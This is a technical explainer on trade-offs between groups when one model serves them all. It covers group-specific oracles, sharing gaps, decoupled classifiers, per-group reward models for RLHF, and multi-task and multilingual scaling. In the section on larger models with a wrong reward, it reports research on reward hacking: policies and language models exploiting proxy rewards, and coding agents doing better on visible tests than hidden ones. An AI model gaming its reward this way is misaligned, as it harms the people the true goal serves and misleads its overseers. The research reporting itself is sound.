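The gains for the named groups also depend on the choice of brackets. Verma and colleagues measured these gains for women in the single highest or lowest bracket of each feature. On the two-group instructions, if "high" and "low" cover three brackets instead of one, the selector's combined gain of 21.5% becomes a loss of 3.4%, and the language model's gain of 6.2% becomes a loss of 8.7%. The selector still does better, but if a health worker had meant the broader groups, both rewards would have left those groups worse off.

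The effects of the calls were also partly synthetic. ARMMAN's records are good enough to estimate how women behave without a call, but workers call too few women to measure what a call changes. Verma and colleagues therefore generated those effects from age, income and education. One of their three settings gave age ten times the weight of education, another did the reverse, and all three made calls more effective for women with lower incomes. How much one group must lose when another gains depends on these choices, so the percentages don't predict what would happen at ARMMAN.

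The simulations also don't locate the true front, because the plotted front covers only 20 candidate rewards and the planner that turns each one into a policy uses an approximation. An untried reward might dominate one that appears to be on the front.

### Later work on the same problem

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) covers both methods and still lists trade-offs between objectives among the subjects that need systematic study. Later papers on the ARMMAN task have mostly tried to make the language model write better rewards.

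In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 9,500 pairs of rewards for 190 instructions. Another language model had judged which reward in each pair led to the better outcome. They compared ordinary training with a version designed to tolerate unreliable judgements, and measured how often each model's rewards beat reference rewards. With the original judgements, the rewards beat the reference 55.0% of the time after ordinary training and 35.3% after robust training. When each judgement had a 30% chance of being reversed, the figures were 45.0% and 63.9%. It is not obvious why noise would improve the robust version so much, so the comparison needs repeating.

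The paper's printed examples show that a reward can favour groups nobody named. Given noisy training data and an instruction to prefer young and elderly women, the ordinary model wrote a reward that gave extra credit for low education and low income. The robust model left out income but kept the credit for low education. Both rewards would move calls towards less educated women, although the instruction concerned only age.

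*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports results comparable to the Decision-Language Model's, using much less computation per instruction. It also explains that the judgements are unreliable because an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" is vague, and because nobody can judge a reward without working out what policy it leads to. Neither paper's main comparison shows what happened to groups the instruction didn't mention.

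Kim and colleagues also tried their portfolios of policies on a health programme of this kind. Three policies were enough to reach at least 60% of the best score for every generalised mean that the portfolios cover. Staff could then compare how each policy affected women of different ages and education levels.

Some researchers have applied the same concern to the training of language models themselves. *TriAlign* (2026) notes that maximising an average return can favour majority or high-performing social groups. It replaces the average with the sum of the logarithms of each group's return, adding a small constant to each return so that a zero doesn't make the sum infinite. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead puts fairness constraints on the learned reward that guides training. Its front describes the trade-off between the reward's accuracy and its fairness, so a point on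 it does not determine how much any particular group gains or loses.

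## Training a separate model for each group as a test

A map of the Pareto front shows how much the other groups lose when one group gains, but only while they all share a model. To find out how well a group could do with a model of its own, a designer can train one for that group alone, known as a group-specific oracle, and compare its results with the group's current results. The difference is the group's shortfall, which may come from the reward, the training, or having to share a model.

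### How to run the test

The comparison is informative only if the two models differ in as little else as possible.

1. Set aside some of the group's members for testing, and train neither model on them.
2. Give the oracle the same architecture, inputs and data about the group as the shared model, and put as much effort into training it. A bigger oracle might do better for that reason alone.
3. Train it on the group's true outcome. An oracle trained on the suspect reward could repeat that reward's mistakes and make the shared model look blameless.
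4. If the group draws on a shared budget, give the oracle only the group's present share.
5. Measure the group's outcome under both models on the members set aside. Repeat the training several times, because results vary from run to run.
6. Search for the best shared model that leaves every other group at least as well off as it is now.

The last step divides the shortfall into two parts. The avoidable part is what a better shared model can recover without a loss to any other group. The rest is the sharing gap, which remains when the shared model is on its Pareto front.

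### Keeping the budget share fixed

Suppose the designer of the call programme trains three oracles, one for each group, and lets each of them use all 90 calls. Each oracle gets its group the maximum benefit, but delivering all three results at once would take 180 calls. Compared with these results, every group would seem badly served, even though the programme has only 90 calls to divide among them.

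With the share fixed, the test measures a gain the programme could achieve. Suppose C now gets 30 calls in the variant where half of the group gains 0.6 units from a call and the other half gains nothing. The shared model chooses whom to call using a pattern that holds in A and B but not in C, so only 15 of the 30 calls reach people who benefit, and C gets 9 units. An oracle with the same records and the same 30 calls could learn C's own pattern and get 18 units without taking any calls from A or B.

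Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, make the same comparison for classifiers. They imagine members of a group asking for a classifier that is more accurate for them but "still classifies the same number of us as positive". Such a request doesn't affect the group's standing relative to others. Fixing the number also makes accuracy easier to interpret. In any group,

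false positives − false negatives = people selected − people who should be selected.

Fixing the number selected also fixes the right-hand side, so the two kinds of error rise and fall together. Among classifiers that select that number, the most accurate therefore makes the fewest errors of each kind.

But a fixed share can also hide neglect. Under the original policy, C gets no calls, and an oracle with no calls can't benefit C either, so the shortfall is zero. The test can show whether a group's calls go to the right people, but not whether the group has enough calls. To check that, the designer can train C's oracle at several budgets, such as 15, 30 and 60 calls, and use the results to work out what C would gain from each transfer of calls and what the other groups would lose.

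### An example with two groups

Suppose a shared model chooses when to send messages to groups A and B, and each group's score is the percentage of its members who read their message when it arrives. Messages are free, so the groups don't compete for a budget.

| Model | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Current shared model | 80 | 60 |
| Oracle for A | 81 | not used |
| Oracle for B | not used | 75 |
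| Best shared model found with A at 80 or more | 80 | 66 |

Group B is 15 points short of its oracle. A better objective or better training would recover 6 of those points without lowering A's score, and the other 9 are B's sharing gap. To find out whether the objective or the training caused the 6-point loss, the designer can retrain the shared model on the old reward with more effort. If B stays at 60 while the old reward reaches its maximum, the reward caused the loss.

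The split between 6 and 9 depends on holding A at 80. If A is allowed to fall slightly below 80, the best shared model might do better on B.

| Lowest score allowed for A | Best score found for B | B's sharing gap | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 66 | 9 | 0 |
| 78 | 70 | 5 | 2 |
| 74 | 74 | 1 | 6 |

The sharing gap means little without the other groups' scores. A designer who reports a gap of 1 point but not group A's loss of 6 points has hidden most of the harm from sharing.

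Both parts are also estimates. The score of 66 is only the best found so far, and a higher one would make the avoidable part larger and the sharing gap smaller. The oracle is a trained model too, so B might be able to score above 75, which would make the sharing gap larger. The scores also have sampling error. With 1,000 test members in B, the 95% margins around 60 and 66 are 4.3 points and overlap, while with 4,000 they shrink to 2.1 points and don't overlap.

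### Reading the results

| Result for the group | Likely causes | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle is much better, and a new shared model matches it at no cost to others | The reward or the training | Correct the reward or train better |
| The oracle is much better, and no shared model found comes close without a loss to others | A shared model that is too rigid or cannot use group membership, or a weak search | A more flexible model, more information, a longer search |
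| The oracle is no better, and both do badly | Noise, poor inputs, too little data, or a type of model that suits nobody | More examples or new measurements |
| The oracle is worse | Too little data from the group alone | Let the oracle learn from other groups' data as well |

In many cases the first two rows both apply in part, as they do for group B.

When the oracle is no better than the shared model, raising the group's weight in the reward is unlikely to help, because even a model trained only for that group doesn't serve it well. More records or different inputs might still improve the results. If B's oracle scores 60 when trained on all of B's records and 52 when trained on half, more records would probably raise the score further. If it scores 60 both times, the inputs may lack whatever determines when people in B read their messages. Chen and colleagues separate these causes more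 carefully by fitting curves that show how error changes with sample size.

An oracle can also score low because the programme neglected that group in the past. If the programme has never called anyone in group C, C's oracle has no call records to learn from.

### The benefit of splitting

An oracle serves a single group, so in effect it always knows which group a person belongs to. The shared model may lack this information. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) study how much this information helps classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions about two groups. They compare a group-blind classifier, which doesn't receive group membership as an input, with a pair of split classifiers, one for each group.

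If L₀(h) and L₁(h) are the losses of a classifier h on the two groups, the benefit of splitting is

min_h max(L₀(h), L₁(h)) − max(min_h L₀(h), min_h L₁(h)).

The first term is the worse-off group's loss under the single classifier that minimizes that loss. The second is the worse-off group's loss when each group has its own best classifier.

With unlimited data, the benefit of training separate models is never negative. Each group's best classifier has a loss on that group no higher than that of any single classifier used for both groups, so the larger of the two groups' losses is no higher either. The same argument works if the separate and shared classifiers must all come from the same restricted class, such as linear models.

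The benefit of splitting differs from the sharing gap because it allows one group's score to fall. In the message example, the shared model that is best for the worse-off group scores 74 for both groups, an error of 26%. The oracles' errors are 19% and 25%, so the benefit of splitting is only 1 point (26 minus 25), although B's sharing gap is 9 points when A keeps its 80.

When the designer may use any classifier, two factors determine how much training a separate model for each group can help. The first is how much the probability of a "yes" differs between the groups for the same inputs. Wang, Hsu and colleagues describe this probability with a labelling function for each group. The second is how similar the groups' inputs are. Separate models help most when people in the two groups have similar records but need different predictions.

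If the labelling functions are the same, one classifier suits both groups and splitting adds nothing. Splitting also adds nothing if the groups' records never overlap, because a group-blind classifier can then recognise each group from its inputs and apply the right rule. If the groups need opposite predictions for every possible record, the benefit of splitting is at most the smaller of ½ and √(1 − T), by Theorem 1 of the paper. Here T is the total variation distance between the groups' inputs, which is 0 when the inputs are distributed identically and 1 when they never overlap. At T = 0 the benefit is exactly ½, so the best group-blind classifier is wrong half the time for at least one group. At T = 0.96 the benefit is at most 0.2.

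The same theorem gives lower bounds showing that when the groups' inputs are similar enough and their labelling functions differ enough, every group-blind classifier faces a trade-off between the groups' accuracy. More data or a larger model can't remove the trade-off, because the bound covers every such classifier. The text-message model without access to age is an example.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues also show why designers should not judge splitting by average accuracy. Splitting can reduce the population's average loss by no more than the smaller group's share of the population. If that group makes up 5% of people, splitting can raise average accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, even if predictions for the group go from always wrong to always right.

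### When data are limited

With limited data, splitting can do harm, because a classifier trained on a small group may fit chance patterns in its sample. Wang, Hsu and colleagues add a term to their bounds for this effect. The term grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the smaller group's sample size. The bounds give little numerical guidance, since the added term can be large even for a simple class of models. With a VC dimension of 10 (a low value on this standard measure of flexibility) and 8,000 people in each group, it is about 0.67 at 95% confidence, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1.

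They also ran experiments on 40 public datasets, using logistic regression and then small decision trees. Splitting helped little when the two groups' best classifiers mostly agreed. In two datasets, the groups had similar inputs but different best classifiers, and splitting helped a lot in both. When both the inputs and the classifiers differed, the bounds did not determine whether splitting would help much. In those cases, splitting logistic regressions always helped noticeably, but splitting decision trees sometimes helped very little.

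These experiments support the account of the two factors, but they provide little evidence about small groups, because each group had at least 8,000 records. The groups were also artificial, since the researchers used the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Dwork and colleagues chose groups in the same way for experiments on 47 datasets, and found that separate classifiers improved performance on many of them and reduced it on far fewer.

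### Decoupled classifiers

A shared model can predict poorly for a group even when group membership is one of its inputs. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which one input, x₁, perfectly predicts the answer within each group. In the majority group, the answer is yes when x₁ is positive, and in the minority group, it is yes when x₁ is negative. A linear classifier multiplies x₁ by a weight, adds an adjustment for the person's group, and predicts yes if the total is above a cut-off. The adjustment can move the cut-off but cannot reverse the effect of x₁, so no such classifier is right more than half the time for both groups. Two linear classifiers, one for each group, would be right every time.

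The paper defines the cost of coupling as the largest difference, over all populations, in average loss between the best shared classifier and the best separate ones. The cost of coupling is at least ¼ for linear classifiers, linear regression and decision trees of limited size, even though all of these can take group membership as an input. This is a worst case, so a designer still has to run the test on their own population.

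Dwork and colleagues also use separate classifiers to make actual decisions, in a procedure they call decoupling. For each group, a standard learning algorithm produces a range of classifiers that select different numbers of people. The designer then picks the combination of one classifier per group that minimises a joint loss, which can include differences in how the groups fare as well as errors. For a programme with 90 places, the designer could consider only combinations that select 90 people in total.

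The joint loss can itself be a misspecified reward. One version in the paper is

(1 − λ)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + λ|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the groups' error rates and λ is the weight on equality. Suppose the choice is between errors of 10% and 20% and errors of 20% for both groups. With λ at 0.4, the joint losses are 22 and 24 points, so the first option wins. With λ at 0.6 they are 18 and 16, so the dominated option wins. Dwork and colleagues prove that this danger begins when λ exceeds ½.

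Some places forbid using different classifiers for different groups in decisions such as hiring. Separate models trained as a test need not be used to make decisions about people, so a designer may be able to learn from them even where deploying them would be illegal. The designer would then have to use the shared model to close as much of the gap as the law allows.

### Where the test can mislead

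The most common difficulty with this test is small groups. If group B has only 60 members, a model trained on B alone may overfit and score badly on new people, which makes the shared model look good by comparison. The separate model also misses anything the shared model learned from group A that applies to B too, such as how a missed appointment predicts the next one.

The remedy for both problems is to let the oracle learn from everyone while judging it only on B. Dwork and colleagues do this by counting each record from outside the group as a fraction θ of a record from inside it. The right θ depends on how similar the groups are. Let Δ limit how much the difference in error between any two classifiers can vary from one group to another. Their error bound favours ignoring outside records altogether once the group has at least

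(2/Δ²) × log(2N/δ)

records of its own, where N is the number of classifiers under consideration and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With a Δ of 0.1, 1,000 classifiers and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 2,100 records. A smaller group should borrow. Where the designer has no estimate of Δ, testing several values of θ on members kept out of training serves the same purpose.

If the shared model still scores higher for a group than the oracle, the designer should use the shared model's score as the better estimate of what the group can get. A negative shortfall means that the oracle underestimated what is possible for the group.

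When groups overlap, two oracles may recommend different things for the same person, such as a woman over 60 who belongs to both "women" and "people over 60". Wang, Hsu and colleagues suggest that people in both groups could choose either classifier. This conflict matters less for a test, since the designer can train one oracle at a time and look at each group's shortfall separately. But the designer can't add the shortfalls to get a total, because some people would be counted twice. Dividing everyone into groups that don't overlap solves this but makes the samples smaller. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 such groups, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far to subdivide.

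The hardest case is when groups affect each other's environment. This is common in reinforcement learning, but neither paper covers it because both study classifiers applied to fixed records. Suppose an oracle controls traffic signals for the drivers on one road. Its results depend on what happens on the other roads, and it could do very well by holding everyone else at a red light. To prevent this, the designer can keep the current policy for all other drivers, let the oracle change only what it does for its own group, and require that nobody else's journey gets longer. The oracle's result is then achievable for that one group, starting from the current policy. Two such oracles might not be able to achieve their results together, because each would change the conditions under which the other was tested.

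### Training on regret

Oracles can also supply a target for training. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off group may maximise the lowest group outcome, but this can make other groups much worse off for the sake of a group that no policy can help much. For example, if the oracles for groups A and B score 82 and 56, a policy chosen this way might lose many points for A to gain a few for B.

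| Policy | Score for A | Score for B | Regret for A | Regret for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 55 | 12 | 1 |
| Second | 80 | 54 | 2 | 2 |

Maximising the lowest score selects the first policy, which gives B 1 point more than the second and A 10 points fewer. A group's regret is its oracle's score minus the score it gets, and minimising the largest regret selects the second policy. B scores low under both policies because its oracle's score is low, and using regret keeps that from dominating the choice.

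When a budget is short, however, minimising the largest regret gives more to groups that have more to gain. In the call programme, the best possible benefits for groups A, B and C are 30, 24 and 18 units. Minimising the largest shortfall from these gives about 37 calls to A, 31 to B and 22 to C, which leaves each group roughly 11.5 units short of its best. Maximising the lowest benefit gives C the most calls and A the fewest. If the designer measures regret as a percentage of each group's best, all three get 30 calls. The designer still has to choose among these rules on ethical grounds, because all three policies are on the front.

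Errors in the oracle's score also make regret wrong. If B's oracle scored 56 only because B had few records, and better data would have raised it to 75, then B's true regret under the second policy is 21 points, not 2. Training on regret would treat B as well served and give the least priority to the group with the poorest data. Designers should check each oracle's learning curve before training against it.

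Ba and colleagues, who train image generators, find that the highest achievable reward differs between prompts. They argue that training towards one common target then leads the generator to exploit flaws in the reward on some prompts, raising the score while the pictures get worse, so their method builds a separate front for each prompt. The same reasoning suggests setting each group's target from its own oracle instead of using a single target for every group, though their experiments concern prompts and not people.

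### Separate reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons how to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If most of the comparisons come from people with similar tastes, the scores may poorly reflect what everyone else prefers. Several recent papers compare a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons with separate models for each group.

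Scores from separate reward models are hard to compare directly. In the usual set-up, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 points to all of one group's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged, but it could change which group seems worst off. Regret, which is a group's best score minus its present one, removes this offset because both scores include the same 5 points. Even a single model can score different kinds of material on different scales. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard reward model gave clearly different ranges of scores to data about being helpful and data about avoiding harm.

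*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) comes closest to the test with groups A and B. It measures how often a reward model correctly predicts which of two answers a user prefers, using two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, it consists of three preference types, each held by 5% of users. The pooled model is trained on all users and also receives each user's identity and history. The minority-only model starts from the pooled model and continues training on minority data.

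| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Pooled, with extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO's unified model | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Zhao and colleagues use the separate models to train the unified model. For each comparison, the unified model learns to match how strongly the model for that user's group favors one answer over the other. It needs no group labels after training.

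On Personal-LLM, the minority's shortfall under the pooled model is 16.3 points. The unified model recovers 4.7 of those points, leaving 11.7, and the majority also gains. On DSP, it recovers 4.8 points of a 13.1-point shortfall, and the majority stays about the same. Giving the minority extra weight, a typical reward patch, raises its accuracy on DSP by 3.1 points but lowers the majority's by 2.0. A designer who tried only that patch might conclude that the majority's loss was unavoidable, even though the unified model does better than the patch for both groups.

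The remaining 11.7 and 8.3 points are tentative estimates of the sharing gap. Zhao and colleagues don't show that the unified model is on the Pareto front, so a better unified model might recover more. The minority-only model also had extra training that the pooled model did not, which breaks the rule of equal effort. Predicting a preference correctly is also only a step towards producing an answer that the user likes.

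In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) measure the answers themselves and show how an oracle can fail a small group. They start from an existing method that learns a separate reward model for each group and then trains one language model to maximise the lowest group's reward. Their alternative treats every group's preferences as a mix of a few common traits, learning the traits from everyone's comparisons and each group's proportions from its own. In their theory, the error of a separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the group's own sample size, while the error of the alternative shrinks with the square root of the whole sample size. For a minority of 1%, the separate model's margin of error is therefore ten times as wide, other things being equal.

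In one experiment, the language model solved school mathematics problems. Both simulated groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted detailed reasoning. The researchers scored the answers with the formula that defined the minority's preferences.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score, separate reward models | Minority's score, shared traits |
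|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true preferences gave the minority 0.415. Separate models did worse than the shared traits for the smallest minorities and better from 15% upwards. The exact point at which separate models became better is uncertain, because they also scored higher with 1% of the data than with 5%, which sample size can't explain. In a second task, continuing film reviews, the shared traits did better at every minority size tested, up to 20%. A designer who had used a separate reward model as the oracle for a 5% minority in the mathematics task would have badly underestimated how well that minority could do.

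*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute because it doesn't train a separate model for each group. The standard method it modifies has a language model write several answers to a prompt, then compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others. The modified method instead compares each reward with past rewards from users with similar preferences. On recommendation and writing tasks, it trained faster and reached a higher average reward than the standard method. But a group's past average is a weaker standard than the best reward the group could get, because the average is low if the group has always had poor answers.

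The extra computing that separate models require is another reason to use them mainly for testing. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, found that reward models trained for separate groups of workers matched each group's preferences better. It leaves open whether the improvement justifies the extra computing, and whether a language model trained on such rewards would write answers that each group prefers.

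## Enlarging the shared model as a second test

Group B's sharing gap of 9 points means that B does worse when it shares a model with A. The model may be too small to serve both groups, or it may be large enough but have failed to learn to serve both.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, every group has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve that group's score fastest, and training moves along the sum of the gradients. If a model has two parameters, and A's gradient is (3, 1) and B's is (−1, 1), the sum is (2, 2). To estimate a group's improvement, we multiply the step by the group's gradient, entry by entry, and add the results. A improves by 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, and B by −1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 0. The two gradients conflict, meaning that they point more than 90 degrees apart.

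Unbalanced data can hurt performance on B even when the groups don't conflict. If 95% of the examples come from A, each training step mostly goes toward fitting A, and training may end before the model has learned B's pattern. The model may also be unable to tell which group a person belongs to, like the text-message model without access to ages, and enlarging it would not fix that.

To find out how much of the gap comes from the shared model's size, the designer can enlarge the model, keep everything else fixed, and measure every group again.

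### Running the test

The data, inputs, objective and budget should stay the same. Settings such as the learning rate may have to change, because values that suit a small network can fail on a large one. The designer should therefore tune both models with equal care.

Suppose a model four times larger scores 74 for B, with A still at 80. The best small model scored 66 for B, so 8 of the 9 points were due to size. The last point could come from any of the other causes or from chance, since the margin of error is about 2 points even with 4,000 test members. The small model could reach 74 for B only if A fell to 74 too, so the larger model removes that trade-off.

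The designer should also train a larger oracle for B. If it scores 75, as the small oracle did, the extra size helped B only by making the model easier to share. If it scores 83, the small oracle was too small even for B alone, and the larger shared model still has a sharing gap of 9 points.

The scores of 66 and 74 come from models trained on the groups' true outcomes. To test the existing reward, the designer has to keep it fixed and enlarge the current model, which scores 60 for B.

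| What holds the group back | Effect of size on the reward score | Effect of size on the group's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A model that is too small | Rises | Rises, without a loss to the others |
| A wrong reward | Rises | Stays low or falls |
| A fixed budget | Changes little | Changes little |
| Hidden group membership | Changes little | Changes little |

The call programme shows how a larger model can make the neglect of a group worse. Suppose the programme's first model is too crude to tell the groups apart and selects people to call at random. Each group then gets about 30 calls, so C gets 9 units and the total benefit is 36. A larger model with the same records learns to tell the groups apart. If the reward is still total benefit, it assigns 60 calls to A, 30 to B and none to C. The total benefit rises from 36 to 42, while C's benefit falls from 9 to 0.

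After that, enlarging the model further changes nothing, because the policy is already the best possible for 90 calls. A larger model could improve on it only by finding people within each group who gain more from a call.

### Larger models with a wrong reward

Pan and colleagues provided the early evidence that stronger optimisation can worsen the effects of a wrong reward. They trained policies on nine misspecified rewards in four simulated environments, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, and scored each policy on the true reward.

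| Environment | Wrong rewards tested | True reward fell as models grew | Sudden shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An Atari flying game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small policies slowed the other cars slightly to let one merge from the slip road. Above a certain size, the policy stopped the merging car, and the average commute time rose. The shift was sudden, so a designer who extrapolated from the smaller models would not have expected it.

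In the pandemic simulation, the wrong reward left out political cost. Larger policy models imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the political cost was high. In the insulin simulation, the wrong reward measured health risk, while the true reward measured the patient's expected cost. Larger policy models reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive, even after accounting for the savings from fewer emergency visits.

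The wrong reward did not always cause harm. In one version of the flying game, which rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger models survived longer and also earned more points, which were the true reward. In the other version, a larger model did no harm, but training for longer, which is another way to strengthen an optimiser, first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

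Most of the wrong rewards were positively correlated with the true ones, even for policies that exploited the difference between them. So a designer can't rule out the problem by checking that the two usually rise together.

We can treat the drivers on the slip road as one group and those on the main road as a second, larger group, although Pan and colleagues did not study groups. In these terms, the larger policy sped up the main-road drivers at the expense of those on the slip road. A designer who enlarged the policy network to help the merging drivers would have stranded them.

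Later work has mostly examined language models, where the effect of size is less uniform. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a threshold, with models exploiting the reward at a rate of 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited their rewards less often. But at 32 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the reward still pointed the wrong way under the weaker of two reward designs, and the model still exploited the reward 11.9% of the time under the better one.

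*SpecBench* (2026) compares how well coding agents do on tests they can see and tests they can't. The difference was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero. *SpecBench* compared different models, though, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, warns that such comparisons don't separate the effect of size from the effects of training or the choice of tasks.

If the reward rises while a group's outcome falls, the designer has good reason to suspect the reward. But a modest improvement for the group doesn't show that the reward is well specified, because a more capable model can improve the group's outcome somewhat even under a bad reward, while most of the neglect remains.

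### Many tasks in one policy

Researchers in multi-task reinforcement learning train one policy on many tasks and often compare it with specialists trained on one task each. If each task stands for a group, the specialists are the oracles, though the papers don't draw this analogy.

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) covers 283 simulated tasks, most of them in robot control. On nine humanoid-robot tasks, gradient conflicts became less frequent as the model grew. One type of shared model, with a separate output for each task, beat the specialists only above a certain size, which fits the prediction for a capacity limit. The specialists stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while the shared model was still improving beyond 250 million.

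Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of three changes: a larger network, a different training loss, and a learned description of each task. They attributed about 60% of the improvement to the larger network and the rest to the other two changes. The loss mattered because tasks with larger rewards also produce larger errors, so they dominate training even when nobody has chosen to favour them. A plain network did worse as it grew, so if enlarging a model doesn't help, the reason may be the network's design rather than the lack of a capacity limit.

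The average can also hide losses. On 26 Atari games, the shared model's mean score relative to human players was 0.849, compared with 0.667 for the specialists, but it scored lower than the specialist on 15 of the games. One of those 15, Ms. Pac-Man, may be a misprint, because the specialist's score for it is identical to its score for a different game. On Bank Heist, the specialist scored 960 and the shared model scored 105. If each game were a group, the higher average would be poor evidence that sharing had harmed no group.

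*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) studied 10 and then 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. When widened to the same number of parameters, a plain network matched or beat networks that other researchers had designed for learning many tasks together, although further increases brought diminishing returns. The paper compared shared models only with one another, so its results don't show how much of the gap between a shared model and specialists can be closed by enlarging the shared model.

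They also found that it matters which part of the system grows. Their method trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward those actions will bring. With the critic at 1,024 units per layer, shrinking the actor to 200 made little difference, but shrinking the critic instead reduced performance substantially. A designer who enlarged only the actor could wrongly conclude that size wasn't the problem.

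For language models, training order alone can produce a gap. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on general chat. Its chat score was 9.6 points below that of a model trained only on chat. With the order reversed, the mathematics score was 1.3 points below that of a mathematics specialist.

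Measuring gradient conflicts doesn't establish the cause either. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), gradients broadly agreed in nine of 16 runs, but even then, training on several domains could do substantial damage. Even where sharing helps overall, its effects can differ within one subject. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained on several domains with a mathematics specialist on 30 competition problems. The shared model did better on 16, worse on 11 and the same on 3.

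### Many languages in one model

Multilingual models provide the clearest measurements of size, because researchers can train specialists for single languages or language pairs. These models learn by prediction and not by reinforcement learning. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compared English-to-Spanish specialists with shared translation models of four sizes. They measured the effect of sharing as

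(specialist's loss − shared model's loss) / specialist's loss,

so a negative value means that sharing did harm. With 15.2 million Spanish examples making up a fifth of the data, sharing did severe harm at 11 million and 44 million parameters and none at 176 million. At 704 million, the shared model was clearly better than the specialist. The number of languages and their similarity to Spanish mattered much less than the model's size, the amount of Spanish data and its share of the total.

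Shaham and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. If a language makes up a share s of the available examples, its share of training is proportional to s^(1/T), where T is the temperature. With two languages at 90% and 10%, the smaller one gets 10% of the training at T = 1, 25% at T = 2 and 39% at T = 5. In the two smaller models, raising T generally helped languages with little data and harmed those with plenty. The two larger models did worse once T reached 3, and values of 1 or 2 were often better for both kinds of language than the usual 5. Giving extra weight to languages with little data was therefore a trade-off in the small models, but could make results worse for all languages in the large ones.

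*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) draws on 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Compared with models trained on a single language, the average penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew. More data also reduced the penalty, but by less. The fitted loss for one language is

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The exponent of 0.11 means that each added language takes up a little capacity. The exponent of −0.04 means that languages also help one another, so each needs slightly less text. To serve four times as many languages without a loss, Longpre and colleagues estimate that a designer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74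 times the total text.

A shortage of training text can look like a shortage of capacity. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in 30 languages. When English made up more than about 40% of that total, the loss on the other languages rose. But when they kept 90 billion tokens for the other languages and added English on top, the loss on those languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the mix. The loss rose in the first experiment because the total was fixed, so more English left less text in the other languages.

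Foroutan and colleagues then held English at 40 billion tokens in a 3-billion-parameter model and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages were in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with either number of languages. When the rarest languages were given extra weight, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which they attribute to noisier data. Introducing the languages in stages did not reduce the interference.

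Recent work also points to a mild capacity limit. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports on adding languages after a model's initial training on general text. The extra languages clearly harmed only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and only on one of two tasks. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The proof shows that such a representation is possible, but training may not find it.

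### When a larger model doesn't help

If enlarging the model doesn't improve B's results, B may have too little data. In the formula from Longpre and colleagues, raising N shrinks only the second term. If the third term is large because D is small, a bigger model will barely reduce the loss. To check, the designer can vary the number of B's records, as with the oracle, but at both model sizes. If enlarging the model helps B more when B has more records, the shortage of data is probably limiting the benefit of size.

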